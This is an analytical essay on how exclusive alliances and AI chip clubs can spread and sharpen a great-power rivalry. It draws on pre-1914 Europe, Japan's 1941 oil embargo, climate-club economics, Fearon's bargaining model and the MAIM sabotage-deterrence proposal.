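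Several of the models include unequal capability. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat the inequality as a product of factors such as national income and military spending, and Roussel and colleagues count compute as part of the gap between the two states. In both models, the gap is fixed before the game begins. Neither state can widen it by withholding chips, and no third country can choose whom to supply.

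Formal models of AI races also leave out alliances. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022), named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes the closest thing to a club. A laggard state agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and in return the leader shares other discoveries. The agreement can hold without outside enforcement, but when the prize for winning is large, it works only if the gap between the two states is within a limited range. This is almost the reverse of an exclusive club, since the leader shares with its rival to keep the rival from racing.

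Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, because fewer competitors usually means less danger. But their formula for teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own, shows that this benefit can disappear if merging raises enmity. Five teams with enmity of 0.4 face a 50% chance of disaster. If they merge into two blocs and enmity stays at 0.4, the chance falls to zero. If merging raises enmity to 1, the chance remains 50%.

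## How closed alliances and clubs spread a rivalry

Two blocs can be more hostile than the states that formed them, because each member takes on its partners' quarrels. In the example of A and B, B can read the published chip agreements, but it cannot check what A's partners have privately promised or what they would do in a crisis. It feels surrounded, so it looks for partners of its own. A then takes B's new bloc as a sign that B was preparing for a confrontation all along.

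States that trade with both sides now come under pressure to choose one. Each state that joins a side makes the remaining neutrals more valuable to the other side. As neutrals run out, A and B find it harder to replace a partner that leaves, so each backs its partners more firmly, even in quarrels where it has no interest of its own.

No step in this sequence requires a greedy state, but the steps aren't automatic. A neutral state can keep dealing with both sides, and a patron can refuse to support a reckless partner.

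### Abandoned or dragged in

*The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (Snyder, 1984) explains why alliances can form even if no state is planning an attack. Its model is a prisoner's dilemma with many players, in which no state is aggressive but none can be sure of the others' intentions. If every state stayed unallied, all would be reasonably safe. But a state that stays alone while others pair up is in danger, so states form alliances that leave them no safer overall.

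The model also assumes that the states are roughly equal in strength and that war moves too fast for anyone to find allies after it starts. Snyder thinks the second assumption has held since about 1870. It also fits chips, because new supplies take years to arrange. Snyder adds that once a state has clearly shown itself to be expansionist, the alliance against it is no longer self-defeating.

Once a state has an ally, it has to worry that the ally will abandon it or drag it into a war over something the state doesn't care about. Snyder calls the second risk entrapment. Firmly supporting the ally makes abandonment less likely but entrapment more likely.

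Suppose that if A gives its partner lukewarm support, the partner has a 30% chance of leaving and a 5% chance of drawing A into a conflict. With firm support, the chances are 5% and 15%. Suppose also that the conflict would do A 20 units of harm. If losing the partner would do 10 units of harm, the expected harm is 4 with lukewarm support and 3.5 with firm support, so A backs its partner firmly. If losing the partner would do only 5 units of harm, the expected harm is 2.5 with lukewarm support and 3.25 with firm support, so A gives only lukewarm support. The partner's quarrel is the same in both cases, and A backs the partner firmly in the first only because it depends on the partner more.

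The rival complicates this choice. Firm support for an ally may provoke the rival, while a friendly approach to the rival may convince the ally that its patron is about to desert it. A vague promise gives the patron more control over the ally but is less likely to deter an attack. Snyder notes that a patron wants to restrain its ally without alienating it and deter its rival without provoking it, and one message is unlikely to do all of this.

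Neutral states have the most freedom to choose while both sides are courting them. Carnegie Endowment (2025) advised Washington to use AI chips as leverage for deals with "geopolitical swing states", and CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended partnerships with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia that would keep both countries behind the United States in compute. Such states can already choose between Pax Silica and WAICO. Richey (2020), in *Buck-passing, Chain-ganging and Alliances in the Multipolar Indo-Asia-Pacific*, expects America's Asian allies to lose opportunities to hedge as the rivalry with China grows.

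### Europe forms two blocs

Europe before 1914 is the classic case of this process. In 1879 Germany and Austria-Hungary promised to help each other if Russia attacked, and Italy joined them in 1882. Germany let a separate treaty with Russia lapse in 1890. That left both Russia and France without a strong ally, and by 1894 they had formed an alliance. Under its secret terms, each promised to fight Germany if Germany attacked the other.

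Britain stayed outside both blocs until it settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907. Neither agreement promised military help. In 1905 Germany challenged France's position in Morocco, partly to show the French that British friendship was worth little. Instead, the challenge led British and French officers to begin planning together for a war with Germany. In November 1906 the German chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, warned parliament about attempts to encircle Germany.

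Grey, the British foreign secretary, understood this fear. According to Snyder, he could see that his increasingly close ties with France and Russia were provoking Germany, but he needed both as allies and worried that they would desert Britain if he tried to reassure Germany. Butterfield's explanation, that leaders cannot imagine the fear they inspire, therefore doesn't fit Grey very well.

### The naval race

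The Anglo-German naval race pushed Britain further towards France and Russia. Germany passed navy laws in 1898 and 1900, the second of which provided for 38 battleships. In 1906 Britain completed HMS Dreadnought, which was so much faster and better armed than earlier battleships that Britain's large existing fleet became much less valuable. Germany increased its building rate to four big ships a year in 1908, and amid public alarm Britain ordered eight the following year. When war broke out in August 1914, Britain had 29 of the new battleships and battlecruisers in service and Germany had 17.

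Germany's aims were not purely defensive, even though the race looks like a spiral. Alfred von Tirpitz, who designed the fleet, called England Germany's most dangerous enemy at sea in an 1897 memorandum. He wanted a fleet strong enough to make Britain concede Germany a larger place in the world. By 1902 Lord Selborne, the minister in charge of the British navy, had concluded that Germany was building for a war with Britain. German fears had some basis too. In 1904 the British admiral John Fisher suggested to the king that the navy destroy the German fleet in harbour without warning, but the king thought Fisher was mad.

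By 1912 Germany was falling behind in the naval race and turning its attention to its army. When the British war minister, Richard Haldane, visited Berlin that February, German leaders wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a continental war in return for limits on their fleet. Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, would promise only not to join an unprovoked attack on Germany, because promising more might have driven France away. The two governments failed to end the naval race largely because of their commitments on land.

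### Allies chained together

*Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (Christensen and Snyder, 1990) explains why some alliances pull their members into war while others fail to act. (This is Jack Snyder. Glenn Snyder described the alliance dilemma.) The political scientist Kenneth Waltz had argued that when several great powers are roughly equal, they may chain themselves to reckless allies, as before the First World War, or "pass the buck" and leave others to stop an aggressor, as before the Second. His theory didn't predict which would happen, and Christensen and Snyder started from that gap.

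Christensen and Snyder argue that how soon states join an ally's war depends on whether their leaders believe attack has the advantage. If leaders expect the ally to fall within weeks, they must help it at once, whatever started the war, but if they expect it to hold out for years, they can wait while others do the fighting.

In 1909 France gave Russia only weak support in a dispute with Austria-Hungary over Bosnia, and Russia was equally lukewarm when France and Germany clashed over Morocco in 1911. After that, French leaders thought war with Germany was close to inevitable, and they feared being abandoned by Russia more than being dragged into a war in the Balkans. Some officials even preferred a war that began in the Balkans, because Russia would then be sure to fight.

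In November 1912 Austria-Hungary mobilized part of its army against Serbia, which Russia supported. The Russians thought their forces were too poorly supplied for war. But Raymond Poincaré, the French prime minister, told their ambassador, "If Russia goes to war, France will also." His war minister, Alexandre Millerand, complained to the Russian military attaché about Russia's weak response. Christensen and Snyder do not think France was actively seeking war, but France seems to have been keener on Russian military measures than Russia was.

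Russia also changed its plans. In 1910 its officers had wanted to finish mobilizing before they attacked Germany, about two weeks after the French. They later feared that France would collapse before then, leaving Russia to face Germany alone. In August 1914 they invaded East Prussia before their army was ready. The Germans moved two army corps away from the western front, which may have helped France slightly, but they surrounded and destroyed a Russian army of 100,000 men at Tannenberg.

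Germany had the most dangerous plan. An earlier German strategy, to defend in the west and make a limited attack on Russia, might have kept a Balkan war local. The Schlieffen Plan instead required Germany to defeat France first, even if the quarrel was with Russia. It also left few troops facing Russia at the start, so Germany depended more on Austria-Hungary and had to take greater risks to protect it.

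Trench warfare soon showed that these beliefs about attack were largely wrong. Britain, which had the Channel and a superior fleet, made the loosest commitment of any great power. This fits the theory, although Britain's reluctance also had domestic causes.

### July 1914

On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb killed Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. Germany promised Austria-Hungary its full support on 5 and 6 July. On 23 July Austria-Hungary gave Serbia an ultimatum it expected Serbia to reject, and declared war five days later. Russia ordered general mobilization on 30 July. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August and on France on 3 August, and Britain entered the war on 4 August after German troops invaded Belgium.

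Grey had tried to restrain both sides by leaving Britain's position unclear. He warned Germany that Britain could not stay neutral too late to affect German decisions. Snyder reports that historians disagree about whether a clear position would have prevented the war.

The German historian Fritz Fischer put most of the blame on Germany. His book *Germany's Aims in the First World War*, published in German in 1961, drew on government archives. He pointed to Germany's promise of support and to a list of war aims that the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, approved in September 1914. The aims included taking territory from France, making Belgium a vassal state and creating an economic bloc under German leadership. In a later book, *War of Illusions*, Fischer emphasized a meeting in December 1912 at which Helmuth von Moltke, the head of the army, told the Kaiser that war was unavoidable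 and "the sooner the better".

The list shows what German leaders wanted once the fighting had begun, when an early victory seemed possible. It is weaker evidence of why they took the risk in July. The 1912 meeting shows that Moltke, the army's chief, favoured war, but it did not lead to a clear plan to start one. His reasoning is also consistent with fear, because he expected Russia to become stronger every year. German leaders may have had both motives.

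In *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), the historian Christopher Clark rejects the search for a single culprit and traces the crisis through the decisions of several governments, each of which took risks and misjudged the others. The head of Serbian military intelligence was involved in arming the assassins. Russia began secret military preparations on 26 July, before Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia. French leaders encouraged Russia to stand firm. Clark's evidence makes it hard to treat Serbia, Russia and France as bystanders, but sharing the blame doesn't show that no government was hostile. Austria-Hungary had decided on a war against Serbia, and Germany had encouraged it.

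The two accounts disagree more about motives than about the alliances. Germany's promise to Austria-Hungary could have been a step towards conquest or an attempt to save its only reliable ally. Christensen and Snyder say that even Fischer's followers accept that Germany stumbled into a world war through misguided attempts to make itself secure. That seems too generous a summary of *War of Illusions*, but it describes a common view that falls between Fischer's and Clark's.

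The case shows that alliances can turn a local war into a much larger one that few leaders wanted. It doesn't prove that escalation can happen without hostile intent, because at least one government chose the local war. Alliances also didn't spread war automatically. Much the same alliances had survived crises in 1905, 1908, 1911 and 1912 without a general war, and Britain and Germany had worked together to restrain their partners in 1912 and 1913. When war came, Italy declared itself neutral, and in 1915 it joined the other side. Wayman's *Bipolarity and War* found a broader correlation between alliances that cluster into two blocs and the likelihood of war.

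Looser alliances have their own dangers, because an alliance that its members won't honour gives no protection against a greedy rival. In the late 1930s, leaders who remembered the trenches of the First World War expected defence to win again. Stalin thought France and Britain could hold Germany off without him, and was astonished when France collapsed in 1940. Hitler could defeat his opponents one at a time because each hoped that someone else would do the fighting.

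Waltz thought two superpowers would largely escape both problems, since neither would depend on its smaller allies for survival. That may be less true of compute. The United States is far stronger than Taiwan or the Netherlands, but it cannot quickly replace TSMC or ASML, so it has a reason to support some smaller partners almost as firmly as France supported Russia.

### How a club differs from an alliance

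An alliance is a promise about what its members will do if someone threatens them, while a club can exist without an enemy. Economists call a shared benefit a club good if many members can use it at once and the club can keep others out, as with a golf course. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) counts military alliances as clubs too, but the club it proposes is meant to get outsiders to join.

He lists four conditions for success. The members must have something worth sharing, each must gain more than it pays in dues, they must be able to exclude or penalize outsiders without much loss to themselves, and no member should want to leave.

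Climate agreements usually fail because a country pays the full cost of cutting its emissions while most of the benefit goes to others. In Nordhaus's climate club, members agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and put a uniform tariff on all imports from outsiders. In his example, the price is $25 a ton, the other high-income countries have joined, and the United States is deciding whether to join. The figures are in billions of dollars a year.

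| | United States joins | United States stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of cutting emissions | −11.9 | −0.3 |
| Benefit from less climate damage | 10.7 | 7.3 |
| **Total without a tariff** | **−1.2** | **7.0** |
| Effect of a 4% tariff on outsiders | 36.7 | −15.6 |
| **Total with the tariff** | **35.5** | **−8.6** |

In Nordhaus's simulations of 15 countries and regions, none joins a climate club unless the club imposes a tariff on non-members. At a carbon price of $25, a tariff of 2% or more is enough to bring them all in, but at $100 even a 10% tariff fails to do so. The tariff also reverses the incentive for the United States, which is better off by $8.2 billion a year staying out without it and by $44.1 billion joining with it.

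These results assume that outsiders don't retaliate. Nordhaus proposes changing trade law to forbid retaliation, but a government that thinks the club is hostile may not obey such a law. Most of the American gain from joining, $36.7 billion, comes from tariffs on the countries still outside. If retaliation wiped out that part of the gain, the United States would still be better off joining, but by only $7.4 billion. If retaliation cost it more than another $7.4 billion, it would be better off outside. Bourany (2024) examines how retaliation affects the stability of climate agreements, in a model with a much higher tariff of 50%.

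A compute club is more likely to provoke retaliation than this design. Outsiders benefit when a climate club cuts emissions, and Nordhaus finds that even countries that refuse to join usually prefer a club with modest tariffs to no club. Outsiders don't benefit in the same way when a rival bloc gets more chips. His tariffs also bring in money for members, whereas a ban on chip sales loses them customers. This gives each member a reason to cheat and the others a reason to watch it closely.

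The purpose of the penalty matters even more, because a climate club succeeds when the last outsider joins and the tariff no longer applies to anyone, whereas a club that exists to keep a rival behind succeeds only as long as the rival stays out.

### Proposals for AI clubs

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes an alliance whose members would regulate their most advanced AI to prevent catastrophes, share its benefits widely, and stop non-members from developing or obtaining high-risk systems. O'Keefe, who previously worked at OpenAI, compares the arrangement to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. He also says it might at first resemble COCOM, the committee through which Western governments restricted exports to the Soviet bloc.

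Most states that accepted the rules could join the club. Poorer members might receive cash, computing capacity or cheap access to AI models, and should help decide what the club offers them. A state that broke the rules could lose access to advanced chips and models. But if a member could leave and keep its chips, sharing might strengthen a future rival, so O'Keefe wants benefits that are useful to members but hard for them to exploit after they leave.

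The proposed club is open in principle, but an outsider could still doubt its purpose. O'Keefe argues that sharing benefits would also serve American security by offering poorer countries an alternative to Chinese development programmes. He does not decide whether the club should admit only democracies. He concedes that governments may be less willing to regulate their own AI projects than those of private companies. China could then face a group that restricted its access to chips in the name of safety while members' military projects escaped the same rules. O'Keefe recognizes part of this problem, saying that the club would be seriously weakened if China built its own chip industry and stayed outside.

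The Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal, met a similar objection. It would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority but let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were in place. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, cites research concluding that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Cold War tensions and worries about sovereignty also undermined the plan. Hatz warns that AI clubs could similarly divide the world into states with the technology and states without it.

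Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposes a more openly exclusive coalition in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argues that democracies should not sell chips, chip-making tools or data centres to the Chinese Communist Party. He writes that if the United States and its democratic allies gained a dominant position in AI, they could defend themselves against autocracies, contain them and limit their use of AI for repression. He fears that the leader's advantage may keep growing, because each generation of AI helps to build the next, and that an autocracy that gained the lead first might be impossible to resist.

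His main motive is fear of what China might do, and he denies any animus towards the country. He also worries about abuses by democracies and wants strict limits on how they use AI against their own citizens. Yet he supports using democratic intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". Even a Chinese government that only wanted to be left alone would have good reason to fear a coalition with these aims. Some of these aims would remain even if the democracies were safe, because they concern how autocracies treat their own people. Under the definition used here, wanting to weaken a rival for that reason counts as hostile intent, even if the reason is a good one.

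In *The Hopium Wars*, a post from October 2024, the physicist Max Tegmark attacks an earlier version of the plan. Amodei had called it an "entente", the name of the alliance that Germany felt encircled by. Tegmark mainly objects that nobody knows how to control artificial general intelligence, so a race between the United States and China would have no human winner. He thinks the plan would harm American security whatever one thinks of China, and he would rather countries built AI tools that people can control.

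Much of the dispute is about how racing would change the chances of two outcomes, permanent AI-backed autocracy and loss of control. Suppose that the two are equally bad and that racing would cut the chance of autocracy from 40% to 10%. The coalition should then race only if doing so adds less than 30 percentage points to the chance of losing control. Amodei and Tegmark would estimate these probabilities very differently. Tegmark's objection would hold even if China did not fear encirclement, and a coalition that solved the control problem could still provoke China.

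Current Affairs, a left-wing American magazine, criticizes Amodei for dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies. The division matters for escalation because it makes membership in an alliance depend on a country's form of government, so China could change its policies and still be excluded.

### Open conditions and named rivals

When a club publishes its conditions, a government outside it knows how to end the penalty, though it may dislike the terms. *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (2026) proposes easier terms for developing countries whose emissions are below agreed limits. They could join with a net-zero target of 2055, and those that stayed out might face lower tariffs. The largest emitters would get no such concessions.

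By contrast, the Carnegie Endowment recommends sorting countries into tiers for access to American chips, with better treatment for partners such as India, Israel and Poland. Such a system can reward good conduct, but Washington still decides which tier each country belongs in.

| Arrangement | What gives a state access | What an excluded rival could do |
|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus's climate club | A minimum carbon price | Adopt the price |
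| Chips for Peace | Safety rules, sharing benefits and denying dangerous AI to outsiders | Accept the rules, unless members also require democracy |
| Amodei's coalition | Being a democracy allied with the United States | Change its form of government and its alliances |
| Chip access by country tier | A place in a favoured tier | Persuade Washington to move it |

Published conditions help only if a peaceful rival could accept them. Suppose the club required inspections of every large data centre. Vaynman and Volpe's "dead zone" suggests that many security seekers would refuse, to protect unrelated secrets. The members might then wrongly take the refusal as proof of bad intentions.

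Suppose 25 of 100 possible rivals are greedy and the other 75 seek security. If the conditions are bearable, perhaps 20 of the greedy states and 15 of the security seekers refuse. A refusal then raises the chance that a rival is greedy from 25% to 57%. If the conditions are so intrusive that all 25 greedy states and 70 of the security seekers refuse, a refusal raises the chance only to 26%. The club then learns almost nothing about its rival from the refusal, and it has given the rival a reason to form its own club.

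Open membership also carries a risk for members, because a greedy state might join to get chips and break the rules later. Members can reduce this risk by releasing benefits gradually and keeping the most dangerous technology under shared control. A club can also ease quarrels among the states it admits. Israel and Qatar, for example, joined the same US-led AI framework within 48 hours of each other in January 2026, according to Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026). But this does little to reassure a rival that the members would never admit.

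## How cutting off a vital supply can provoke a rival

A state that an exclusive club will never admit has to plan for a future without whatever the club controls. In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), the political scientist Dale Copeland argues that such expectations matter more than how much a state trades today. Liberal theorists have long expected trade to prevent war because fighting would interrupt it. Realist theorists, who see states mainly as competitors for power, reply that trade makes a state vulnerable and gives it a reason to seize what it needs. Copeland thinks both can be right. A state that expects trade to continue has good reason to keep the peace, while one that expects its supplier to stop selling may prefer to fight, even if the two import the same amount.

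### What a dependent state expects to lose

In *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016), Copeland replies to three critics of his book and uses an example to show how he measures dependence. An economy produces 100 units without trade and 110 with it. If its partner later stops trading, output drops to 85, because the country has specialized in industries that rely on foreign supplies. Copeland counts the whole drop of 25 as dependence. He thinks liberals count only the 10 units gained from trade, and realists only the 15 units by which output falls below its original level of 100.

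Suppose this country could also go to war to seize its own supplies, which would leave it with 95 units on average. If it sees an 80% chance that trade will continue, it can expect 105 units from peace and has no reason to fight. If it sees only a 30% chance, it can expect 92.5, and war looks better, even though current trade is the same in both cases.

Patrick Shea, one of the critics, objects that a country can retool after a cut-off and get back to its starting level of 100. Copeland answers that its rivals might have grown to between 115 and 130 by then, which would leave it much weaker by comparison. Copeland's answer works only if the country cares about relative strength, though a country seeking security often has to.

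Copeland tested the theory on 40 cases of great-power conflict between 1790 and 1991, and says trade expectations mattered in about 87% of the cases he could use. Benjamin Fordham, another critic, points out that Copeland chose only crises, wars and the years leading up to them, which leaves out calm relationships such as the one between Britain and the United States after 1896. The cases can therefore show how fear of losing trade contributed to wars, but not how often such fear leads to war.

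### Control of a hub

A supplier has the most power when its customers have no alternative. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman named the use of this power "weaponized interdependence" in a 2019 article. Networks such as international banking tend to grow around a few hubs, because each new user gains most by joining the hub others already use. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). Governments have used SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to arrange international payments, in both ways. American officials searched its records for terrorist finances after 2001, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

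A hub can become a weapon without having been built as one. Firms choose it because it is cheap and convenient, and by the time a government notices the hub's power, other countries already depend on it. ASML and TSMC reached their positions in the chip industry in much this way. A country that depends on a hub therefore learns little about a rival's intentions from the hub's existence, and has to guess how the governments with authority over the hub will behave later.

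A promise never to use the chokepoint is hard to believe, because the state that controls it will still be tempted to use it later. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) shows that this lack of credibility alone can lead to war. In its model, a weaker state invests in its economy, and a dominant state then takes part of the returns, for example through tariffs or sanctions. The weaker state can protect its share only by threatening to fight. If it has a 50% chance of winning a war, it expects to keep about half of the returns on any extra investment, so it invests too little and the two states together end up poorer.

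Suppose full investment would produce a surplus of 1 in each period. With one simple formula for the returns, the surplus falls to 0.75 if the weaker state has a 50% chance of winning a war, and to 0.51 if it has a 30% chance. War destroys wealth, but the winner can then invest freely. In the two-period version of the model, if states value the second period at 90% of the first, war is inevitable when the two sides' combined losses from fighting would be less than about 0.12 per period at 50% odds, or 0.23 at 30% odds. Weakness can therefore make war more likely, because a weak state has less to lose if peace ends.

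The dominant state in these equations takes whatever it can get, as a greedy state would. Monteiro and Debs argue that real states often restrict a rival's economy because they fear what it will do with its wealth. Either motive gives the weaker state the same reason to fight. Monteiro and Debs think trade institutions such as the World Trade Organization reduce the danger of war by making it harder to single out one country. But they note that an institution that helped its members exclude a country would increase that danger, and an exclusive club for compute would be such an institution.

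### A deal that nobody can promise to keep

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why states fight when war destroys things they could have shared. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which a bargain that both sides would accept fails because one of them will later have reason to break it. This can happen even when neither side misjudges the other. In his model of preventive war, both states know each other's strength and aims, and neither wants to fight for its own sake.

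Suppose two states, A and B, divide a prize worth 1 in every period. A is growing stronger, so its chance of winning a war rises from p₁ now to p₂ from the next period on. In each period A proposes a division, and B either accepts it or fights. The winner of a war keeps the whole prize forever, and fighting reduces B's payoff by c. Both states value a payoff in the next period at δ times the same payoff today. If δ is 0.9, owning the prize forever is worth 10.

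If B fights now, it can expect

(1 − p₁)/(1 − δ) − c.

If B waits, A will use its greater strength to demand p₂ + c(1 − δ) of the prize in every later period, which leaves B just willing to accept. The most that A can offer in the meantime is the whole prize for one period. Waiting therefore brings B at most

1 + δ[(1 − p₂)/(1 − δ) − c].

B attacks if the first amount is larger than the second. With the terms rearranged, this means

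δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

Suppose δ is 0.9, p₁ is 0.4 and c is 2. If A's chance of winning is about to rise to 70%, the left side is 0.23 and the right side is 0.02. Fighting now is worth 4 to B and waiting is worth at most 1.9, so B attacks. If A's chance will rise only to 45%, the left side is 0.005. Waiting can then bring B 4.15, which is more than the 4 from fighting, so B stays at peace. B attacks if A's chance is about to rise above roughly 47%.

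The war leaves both sides worse off than a permanent equal split, which would have given each of them 5. If A also loses 2 by fighting, B ends up with 4 and A with 2. But once A's chance of winning has reached 70%, it can demand 90% of the prize and B will have to agree. B knows this now, and A has no way to commit itself to keeping the split equal.

Fearon stresses that B fears the peace it would have to accept, not a later attack by A. B already understands A perfectly, so the usual remedies for mistrust don't help.

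The model may still depend on hostile intent. A uses its new strength to take more, and a state that wanted only security and already felt safe would have no reason to do that. Fearon answers that opportunity changes what states do, whatever their overall aims. German and Austrian leaders in 1914 feared that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans. Russia could have promised not to, but Fearon thinks it would have been tempted to push harder even if it had no wish to conquer Austria-Hungary. The model shows that war can happen without a desire for conquest, but it still requires two states that want more of the same thing.

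Many wars have had preventive motives. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who thought every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon is more cautious, because German leaders seem to have hoped early in the 1914 crisis that Russia would back down. He concludes that a closing window of opportunity usually adds to other causes of war.

### Japan and the oil embargo

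In Fearon's model the declining state attacks, but Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941 while its economy was growing faster than America's. According to Monteiro and Debs, Japan's economy was 15% of the size of America's in 1929 and 23% in 1940. *Growth, Import Dependence and War* (Bonfatti and O'Rourke, 2014) explains how a rising state can still fear that its chance to act is passing. As its industry grows, it needs more imported raw materials, which a stronger naval power can block.

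Suppose that the rising state's industry grows from 100 to 150 while its own raw materials grow only from 60 to 66, and that the leading state grows from 200 to 240. In peacetime, the rising state's share of their combined strength rises from 33% to 38%. In a war, a blockade would limit it to its own materials, so its wartime share falls from 23% to 22% over the same period. Because it is becoming easier to defeat even as it gets richer, it has a motive to fight sooner. The leader could remove that motive by giving up its power to blockade, but Bonfatti and O'Rourke find that it may refuse if the rival is catching up quickly.

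Just before the war, Japan produced about 17% of the iron ore it used, 41% of the aluminium and 20% of the crude oil. A group of Japanese officers had watched the blockade of Germany in the First World War and concluded that their country would be safe only if it could supply itself. The United States raised its tariffs sharply in 1930, and Britain and its dominions began to favour each other's goods in 1932. Officers who wanted an empire saw these measures as proof that Japan could not rely on foreign markets.

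Each side then took steps that confirmed the other's fears.

| Period | Japan | The United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1930–1932 | Seizes Manchuria, a resource-rich region of China | Raises tariffs |
| 1937–1939 | Wages full-scale war in China | Urges companies to stop selling some goods to Japan |
| 1940 | Enters northern French Indochina and allies with Germany and Italy | Ends its commercial treaty with Japan and restricts aviation fuel and scrap metal |
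| July 1941 | Occupies southern Indochina, within reach of the oil of the Dutch East Indies | Freezes Japanese assets and stops oil exports |
| September–November 1941 | Sets a deadline for talks and prepares for war | Demands that Japan leave Indochina and China |

Japan got about 80% of its oil imports from the United States, according to Defense Media Network's *The "Noose Around Japan's Neck"*. Japanese military leaders estimated that their reserves would last two years at most. In the week of the embargo, the Cabinet Planning Board admitted in *Resources Necessary to be Mobilized for the Execution of War* (1941) that years of effort to make Japan self-sufficient had failed.

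The government met before the emperor on 6 September. In *Explanation by Chief of Naval General Staff Nagano at the Imperial Conference*, Nagano (1941), the head of the naval staff, warned that Japan was using up its oil "day by day" and that its power to defend itself was shrinking. The conference resolved in *Lines of Action in the Execution of Japan's National Policy* to risk war for "self-preservation and self-defense", and to decide on war if diplomacy showed no promise by early October.

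The same conference set out what Japan wanted from the talks. The first demand in the appendix to *Decision Following the Imperial Conference of September 6, 1941* was that the United States and Britain must not obstruct Japan's plans for China. At a meeting of ministers on 12 October, Foreign Minister Teijiro Toyoda still saw room for an agreement, according to JACAR, Japan's online archive of historical records. But the war minister, Hideki Tojo, would not withdraw the army from China, and within a week he became prime minister.

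Historians disagree about whether the United States meant to impose a complete oil embargo on Japan. Bonfatti and O'Rourke follow the view that President Roosevelt had not planned one, but State Department officials turned the sanctions into one. Lehmann (2009) argues that the embargo was deliberate and grew out of a policy dating from the years after the First World War. Copeland thinks Roosevelt kept the sanctions in place for a defensive reason. Germany had invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, and Roosevelt feared that Japan would use American oil to attack the Soviets from the east.

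Fear explains well both the timing of the war and Japan's choice of such a strong enemy. Record (2009) notes in *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* that Japan faced an opponent with ten times its industrial capacity. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, had warned in 1940 that Tokyo would burn to the ground three times. Japanese leaders went ahead because they thought their chances would be worse in a year. Shea objects that if expectations drive states to war, Japan should have attacked before the oil stopped. Copeland replies that states usually try to restore trade first, and Japan held three rounds of talks in 1941.

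Japan was in this position because of its own aggression. The United States tightened its restrictions as Japan conquered more territory, and offered to restore trade if Japan gave up those conquests. Japan also needed much of the oil for the war it had started. Bonfatti and O'Rourke cite the economic historian Yasukichi Yasuba, who argues that Japan had no shortage of resources until it went to war. They reply that military planners cared about what they would need in wartime. That may accurately describe the planners' thinking, but it makes their reasoning circular, because they needed Southeast Asia to be ready for a war with the Western powers, and taking it would start that war.

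A state seeking only security would have stopped expanding once it was sure of its supplies, but by Copeland's own account, Japan would have used them to attack the Soviet Union. Another of his critics, Richard Maass, points out that Japan's worry about decline is hard to tell apart from a wish to dominate the region. Even so, the American terms would have worried a less ambitious government. After leaving China, Japan would have relied even more on American oil, and Washington could have made further demands. Japan fits Glaser's description of a state that is both greedy and insecure. Record calls Japanese aggression the root cause of the war but concludes that the embargo provoked Japan instead of frightening it into retreat. The case therefore shows that a cut-off can bring forward a war with a greedy state, but not that it can push a peaceful state into war.

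### Who sees a closing window in compute

If A's chip agreements shut out state B, B can expect to fall behind in AI for as long as A's group keeps adding computing power and B cannot. If B also believes that advanced AI will decide wars, it expects A's p₂ to be much higher than p₁. But A may also expect its own position to weaken. B is now spending heavily on its own chip factories, and once they work, A's control over the chip supply will give it little leverage. A therefore has a reason to use that control before then. Each state could expect the other to gain on it, because B is looking at the next few years and A at the years after that.

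A state that leads in AI may want to make its temporary advantage permanent before its rival catches up, and the rival may want to stop it in time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think preventive war is especially plausible if a state cannot credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate others. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state develops superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war, mainly because of the commitment problem.

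This argument holds only if war is not too costly. In the example above, with p₂ at 0.7, B attacks only if war costs it less than 5, or half of everything at stake. If war costs more, B does better to accept almost any terms. War between nuclear powers would almost certainly cost more than that. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to keep its nuclear monopoly, which lasted until 1949. Fearon's mechanism is therefore a better guide to less costly steps, such as sabotage or a ban on mineral exports, than to open war.

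Chips also differ from oil. Japan's oil reserves shrank every day, but a data centre keeps working after an embargo begins, so B loses growth and future upgrades before it loses what it has. B would also gain less than Japan did from seizing its rival's supply, because an army can pump oil from a captured field, but a captured chip factory soon needs foreign machines, parts and engineers. B might still gain from destroying that supply.

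A could try to calm B by selling it chips, but the chips would make B stronger in the next dispute. Fearon describes a similar problem from 1939, when the Soviet Union demanded some small Finnish islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries fought a war that both wanted to avoid. Powell (2006) argues that this problem and preventive war share a basic mechanism. Fearon adds that the problem leads to war only if even the smallest possible concession would shift the balance of power abruptly. That makes chips easier to bargain over than a strategic island, because A can sell them in small batches and stop if B breaks the terms.

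### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose turning the temptation to strike into a deterrent. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state made an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and a state that expected this would not try. The rivals might secretly corrupt a training run, launch a cyberattack on a data centre or, in the extreme case, bomb it.

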